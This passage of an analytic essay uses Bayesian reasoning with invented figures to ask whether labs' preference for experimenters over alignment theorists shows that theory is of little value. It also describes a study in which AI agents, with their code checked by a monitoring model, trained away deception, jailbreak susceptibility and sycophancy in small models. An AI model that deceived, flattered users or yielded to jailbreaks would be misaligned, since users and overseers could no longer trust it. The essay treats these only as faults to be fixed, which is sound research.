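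| Bottleneck | Yes, if it takes little staff time (fits) | Only those without a backlog of experiments (fits) | Not while experiments are waiting (open) | Yes, once someone has time to test it (mixed) | Yes (open) |
| Bias | Less than it is worth (open) | Yes, unless they share the labs' outlook (fits) | Rarely (open) | Less than would help them (open) | Not soon (open) |
| Supply | Yes, for theorists who won't join (fits) | Fewer than they want (mixed) | Yes, because they are hard to replace (open) | Yes, if staff can follow it (mixed) | Vacancies rise, but appointments lag (open) |

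Payments to outsiders slightly favour the explanations on which theory is valuable. OpenAI gave money to the British Alignment Project and said it wanted outsiders to pursue theoretical ideas. Anthropic was a backer when the fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At least eight other organizations also backed the fund. Sharing the cost in this way fits the capture explanation.

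Some payments to mathematicians shouldn't count as spending on alignment theory. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The programme will pay for workshops and other help for mathematicians who want to check and understand results produced by AI. Companies whose models produce those results have an obvious interest in that work.

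Theory has gained ground at organizations without products since 2024, when MATS found that non-profits mainly wanted experimenters. Sequent, a non-profit announced in June 2026, brings together researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team to work on theory and on experiments that draw on it. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million. Hemmadi reports that MAISI, Jacob Tsimerman's new institute, plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The research organization PrincInt and the Fields Institute in Toronto have advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematics of interpretability, at C$70,000–90,000 a year.

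Capture, bias and some versions of supply all predict growth of this kind outside the labs. But Sequent is partly a merger of existing groups, and a semester's visit is a small commitment. MAISI's first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, which asked for experimental proposals in 2022. The funder may now see more value in theory, or it may have enough money to fund more of everything.

We don't know whether labs keep theorists working on theory. Boaz Barak went on to help train models at OpenAI, and Scott Aaronson worked on watermarks, but two careers are too few to settle the question. Sequent warns that someone who joins a lab with a promise of pursuing a different approach may still struggle to resist "the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Sequent competes with the labs for the same people, so it has a motive to say this.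 A better test would compare what theorists published before and after they joined a lab. If either the low-value or the bottleneck explanation is right, theorists should move into experiments, but if the cause is a bottleneck, they should return to theory once the backlog clears.

Labs do use some published theory. Anthropic's debate experiments and its stress-testing both draw on theoretical work. But Sequent, which is raising money for theory, concedes that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. That could be because theory has little value or because the labs are biased. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a published result that would have helped a lab but that the lab ignored.

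MAISI may make this easier to observe. It intends to bypass academic peer review to release its ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Labs could then use the ideas sooner, but they would need staff who can follow a proof, because they would have to do more of the checking themselves.

### From 50% to 41%

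The argument depends on how likely the labs would be to hire this way if theory were valuable. We can calculate that probability from its components, using invented figures.

Let a masking cause be any mixture of capture, bottleneck, bias and supply that is strong enough to make labs avoid theorists whose work is valuable. Suppose that if theory is valuable, there is a 0.7 probability that a masking cause is at work. The pattern then has probability 0.9 with a masking cause and 0.1 without one. In all, its probability if theory is valuable is

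0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If theory is of little value, let the pattern have probability 0.95. A reader who starts from even odds should then put the probability that theory is valuable at

0.66 / (0.66 + 0.95) = 0.41

The hiring pattern is about 1.4 times as likely if theory is of little value (0.95) as it is if theory is valuable (0.66). This lowers the probability that theory is valuable from 50% to about 41%.

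Now add the observation that non-profits also preferred experimenters. Suppose this had probability 0.8 if theory is of little value and 0.4 if it is valuable. The second figure is lower than for the labs because a body without a product has fewer reasons to pass over valuable work. If the two observations are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

(0.66 × 0.4) / (0.66 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.26

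The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Estimate after the labs' pattern | Estimate after both observations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 26% |
| Masking cause has probability 0.3, not 0.7 | 26% | 15% |
| Masking cause has probability 0.9, not 0.7 | 46% | 30% |
| Pattern with a masking cause has probability 0.7, not 0.9 | 35% | 21% |
| Pattern without a masking cause has probability 0.3, not 0.1 | 43% | 27% |
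| Pattern if theory is of little value has probability 0.8, not 0.95 | 45% | 29% |
| Non-profits' preference if theory is valuable has probability 0.2, not 0.4 | 41% | 15% |
| Non-profits' preference if theory is valuable has probability 0.7, not 0.4 | 41% | 38% |
| Reader starts at 20%, not 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Reader starts at 80%, not 50% | 74% | 58% |

The conclusion depends most on the reader's starting point. Someone who was initially 80% confident that theory is valuable, because of the arguments for it, would still think this more likely than not after counting both observations at full strength.

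Of the other inputs, the probability of a masking cause matters most for the labs' pattern. A reader might reach 0.7 by giving each of the four explanations a 26% chance of being strong enough on its own and treating them as independent, since 1 − 0.74⁴ is about 0.7. At 10% each, the chance that at least one is strong enough would be 0.34, and at 40% each it would be 0.87. The explanations aren't quite independent, since a lab that looks only a year ahead will probably also have a backlog of urgent experiments. But a masking cause can be likely even if each explanation is unlikely to be strong enough by itself.

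### Two observations with one cause

The 26% figure is based on the assumption that the labs' and the non-profits' choices are independent once we know whether theory is valuable. That is probably false, because if theory is valuable but good theorists are hard to recognize, labs and non-profits will both hire experimenters for the same reason.

We can allow for this without changing the totals. We split the 0.7 for masking causes into 0.375 for those that affect both labs and non-profits, such as supply, and 0.325 for those that affect only labs, such as capture. We assume that non-profits prefer experimenters with probability 0.9 when a shared cause is present and 0.1 when none is. If theory is valuable, the overall probability that non-profits prefer experimenters is still 0.4. The table applies these figures to 2,000 equally likely worlds.

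| Kind of world | Number of worlds | Labs and non-profits both prefer experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of little value | 1,000 | 760 |
| Theory valuable, shared cause | 375 | 304 |
| Theory valuable, cause affects only labs | 325 | 29 |
| Theory valuable, no masking cause | 300 | 3 |

Theory is valuable in 336 (about 31%) of the 1,096 worlds where both prefer experimenters. Treating the observations as independent gave 26%, which overstated the evidence against theory.

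In the same table, a shared cause is at work in about half of the worlds where theory is valuable and the labs have their observed preference. Adding the non-profits' preference leaves 336 worlds, and a shared cause is at work in 304 of them, or 90%. The non-profits' choices are therefore better evidence about why labs would pass over valuable theory than about whether theory is valuable. They count heavily against explanations that apply only to companies.

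If the non-profits had copied the labs, or if one funder had chosen for all of them, their preference would add no evidence, and the estimated chance that theory is valuable would stay at 41%. Mistakenly counting ten non-profits as ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 against theory, would lower that estimate to less than 0.1%.

The plans of Sequent and MAISI also make the observation less certain than it was in 2024. If the non-profits now seem evenly divided, their preference is weak evidence either way.

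### When AI runs the experiments

Cheap experiments offer the most informative test under way because they can help labs clear any backlog of untested ideas. If labs want experimenters because of that backlog, clearing it should raise their demand for people with ideas. If they avoid theorists because theory achieves little, clearing it should not change that demand.

Most of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They also expected that, within two to five years, demand would fall for junior staff who carry out technical work and rise for people with research taste and strategic judgement.

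This forecast shouldn't be given too much weight. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 MATS study had predicted demand, a MATS team member replied that the organization hadn't specifically assessed this, though the earlier predictions seemed roughly right. The team member proposed checking again in two years.

The forecast assumes that AI will learn to run experiments before it learns to choose them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether AI can do both. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find training methods that would reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

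Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

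Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

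For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a smaller trial closer to a lab's real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

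Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical safety research. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

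Agents were still much cheaper than human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chip, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, about as much as six and a half hours of one researcher's time.

The result most relevant to the forecast about Connectors is that the agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started with one of the human ideas. Each condition had 30 runs, and agents given a human idea could improve or abandon it. If the same result held for alignment research in general, labs would soon need fewer people with ideas as well as fewer people to test them, and the forecast would be wrong.

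There are good reasons to doubt that it holds in general. The human ideas were proposals for training methods, so the experiment did not test the value of theory. Both sets of agents had also read the same survey of human research. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. An automated lab could likewise get theory from what its agents read rather than by hiring theorists.

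Before the agents started, people had also done the conceptual work of deciding which faults mattered and finding benchmarks for them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to problems that people can't easily measure or supervise. A fault can't have a benchmark until someone has described it, and describing it is the kind of work a Connector might do.

Some alignment experiments still take a lot of time and compute. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to observe them reliably. A lab could have more than enough capacity for half-hour experiments and still have a long backlog of slow ones. We should also want someone outside Anthropic to replicate the research, because Anthropic sells the models that did it, and its models also ran and judged the behavioural audits.

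### What a rise in theory hiring would show

Suppose experiments become much cheaper over the next few years, and the probability that labs then clearly increase their hiring of alignment theorists is 0.4 if theory is valuable and 0.1 if it is of little value. The first figure is well below 1 because capture, bias or supply could still hold hiring down. A clear increase would raise the estimated probability that theory is valuable from 31% to about 64%, while no clear increase would lower it only to about 23%.

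A rise in appointments would therefore be much stronger evidence than no rise. It would support the bottleneck explanation in particular, because no other explanation in the table predicts a prompt increase. Without a rise, evidence from outside the labs would help. Rapid growth at places like Sequent while the labs stood still would point to capture or bias. If theory groups outside the labs also shrank while money was available and experiments were cheap, low value would become more likely. Theorist vacancies that stayed open for a long time would suggest a supply problem.

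Sequent and MAISI will affect the result, because they recruit people whom labs might otherwise have hired. Sequent admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse. But *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by an academic, claims that senior researchers are leaving for frontier labs as AI begins to prove theorems that could have made a career. If many able mathematicians want lab jobs and labs still employ few of them on alignment, a shortage of candidates will be a weaker explanation for the low hiring.

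Anyone counting theorists would have to check what they work on. *OpenAI Conference at KITP*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, reports that all six organizers of a recent conference on AI for physics were working for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists. This shows that OpenAI uses theoretical physicists, but it isn't evidence of demand for alignment theory. It does weaken the claim that labs can't engage theorists who would fail a coding interview. But a physicist's reputation is easier to check than an alignment theorist's, so labs would still have trouble recognizing good alignment theorists.

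### When mathematics becomes cheap too

AI is also reducing the human work that mathematics requires, which complicates the test. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (September 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved over 100 world-class mathematical problems less than a month after its training began. If a lab can get proofs from its own model, it may do far more alignment theory without hiring any theorists.

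Which kind of researcher a lab will be short of depends on how much AI increases its output of both ideas and tests. The invented lab has 120 ideas and runs 95 tests a year. If AI triples only the tests, another theorist becomes the better hire. If AI also triples the ideas, the lab has 360 ideas for its 285 tests and should still prefer another experimenter. The theorist becomes the better hire only if AI multiplies the output of ideas by less than about 0.8 times as much as it multiplies tests (95 divided by 120).

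AI will probably automate different parts of theory at different times. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that work is easier to automate when people can evaluate the results. Experiments provide feedback, and people can check a formal proof. They evaluate conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, and they often disagree. On this view, AI should become good at proving theorems and running experiments before we can trust it to decide what "aligned" ought to mean. Sequent similarly thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

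Demand could therefore rise for people who choose the definitions and fall for people who prove the theorems, even though both count as theorists. Carlsmith also expects that automated empirical researchers could help with conceptual work by testing ways to evaluate it. Demand for human Connectors might then rise for a few years and fall again.

Sequent is betting that automation will make theory more valuable. It reasons that agents can produce far more research than people can check, and that theory gives people a second way, besides experiments, to filter out false progress. Its claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" is a slogan rather than a measurement. Sequent concedes that its own theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will need an experiment to back it up.

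For these reasons, headcount may become a poor measure of a lab's interest in theory. The computing time a lab spends on alignment theory and the share of its senior researchers' time spent checking the results would be better measures. If both stayed near zero after proofs became easy to produce, the lab could no longer blame the cost or difficulty of hiring theorists.

### One famous appointment

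A celebrated appointment, such as the one at OpenAI that Tsimerman announced, gets more attention than any of this, but it should change the estimate very little. Because such appointments are unusual, people hear about them and not about the experimenters who joined in the same month.

Suppose that the three labs together make 30 senior alignment appointments a year, and that each has a 10% chance of going to an eminent theorist if theory is valuable and a 5% chance if it is of little value, perhaps because the lab wants prestige. The chance of at least one such appointment in a year is then 96% if theory is valuable and 79% if it is of little value. News of one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in theory's favour, which would raise the estimated probability that theory is valuable from 41% to 46%.

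A full list of the year's appointments would be much more informative and could reverse the conclusion. If six of the 30 were eminent theorists, the same 41% would rise to about 92%. If the famous appointee were the only one, the estimate would fall to about 22%, because the list would include three on average if theory were valuable.
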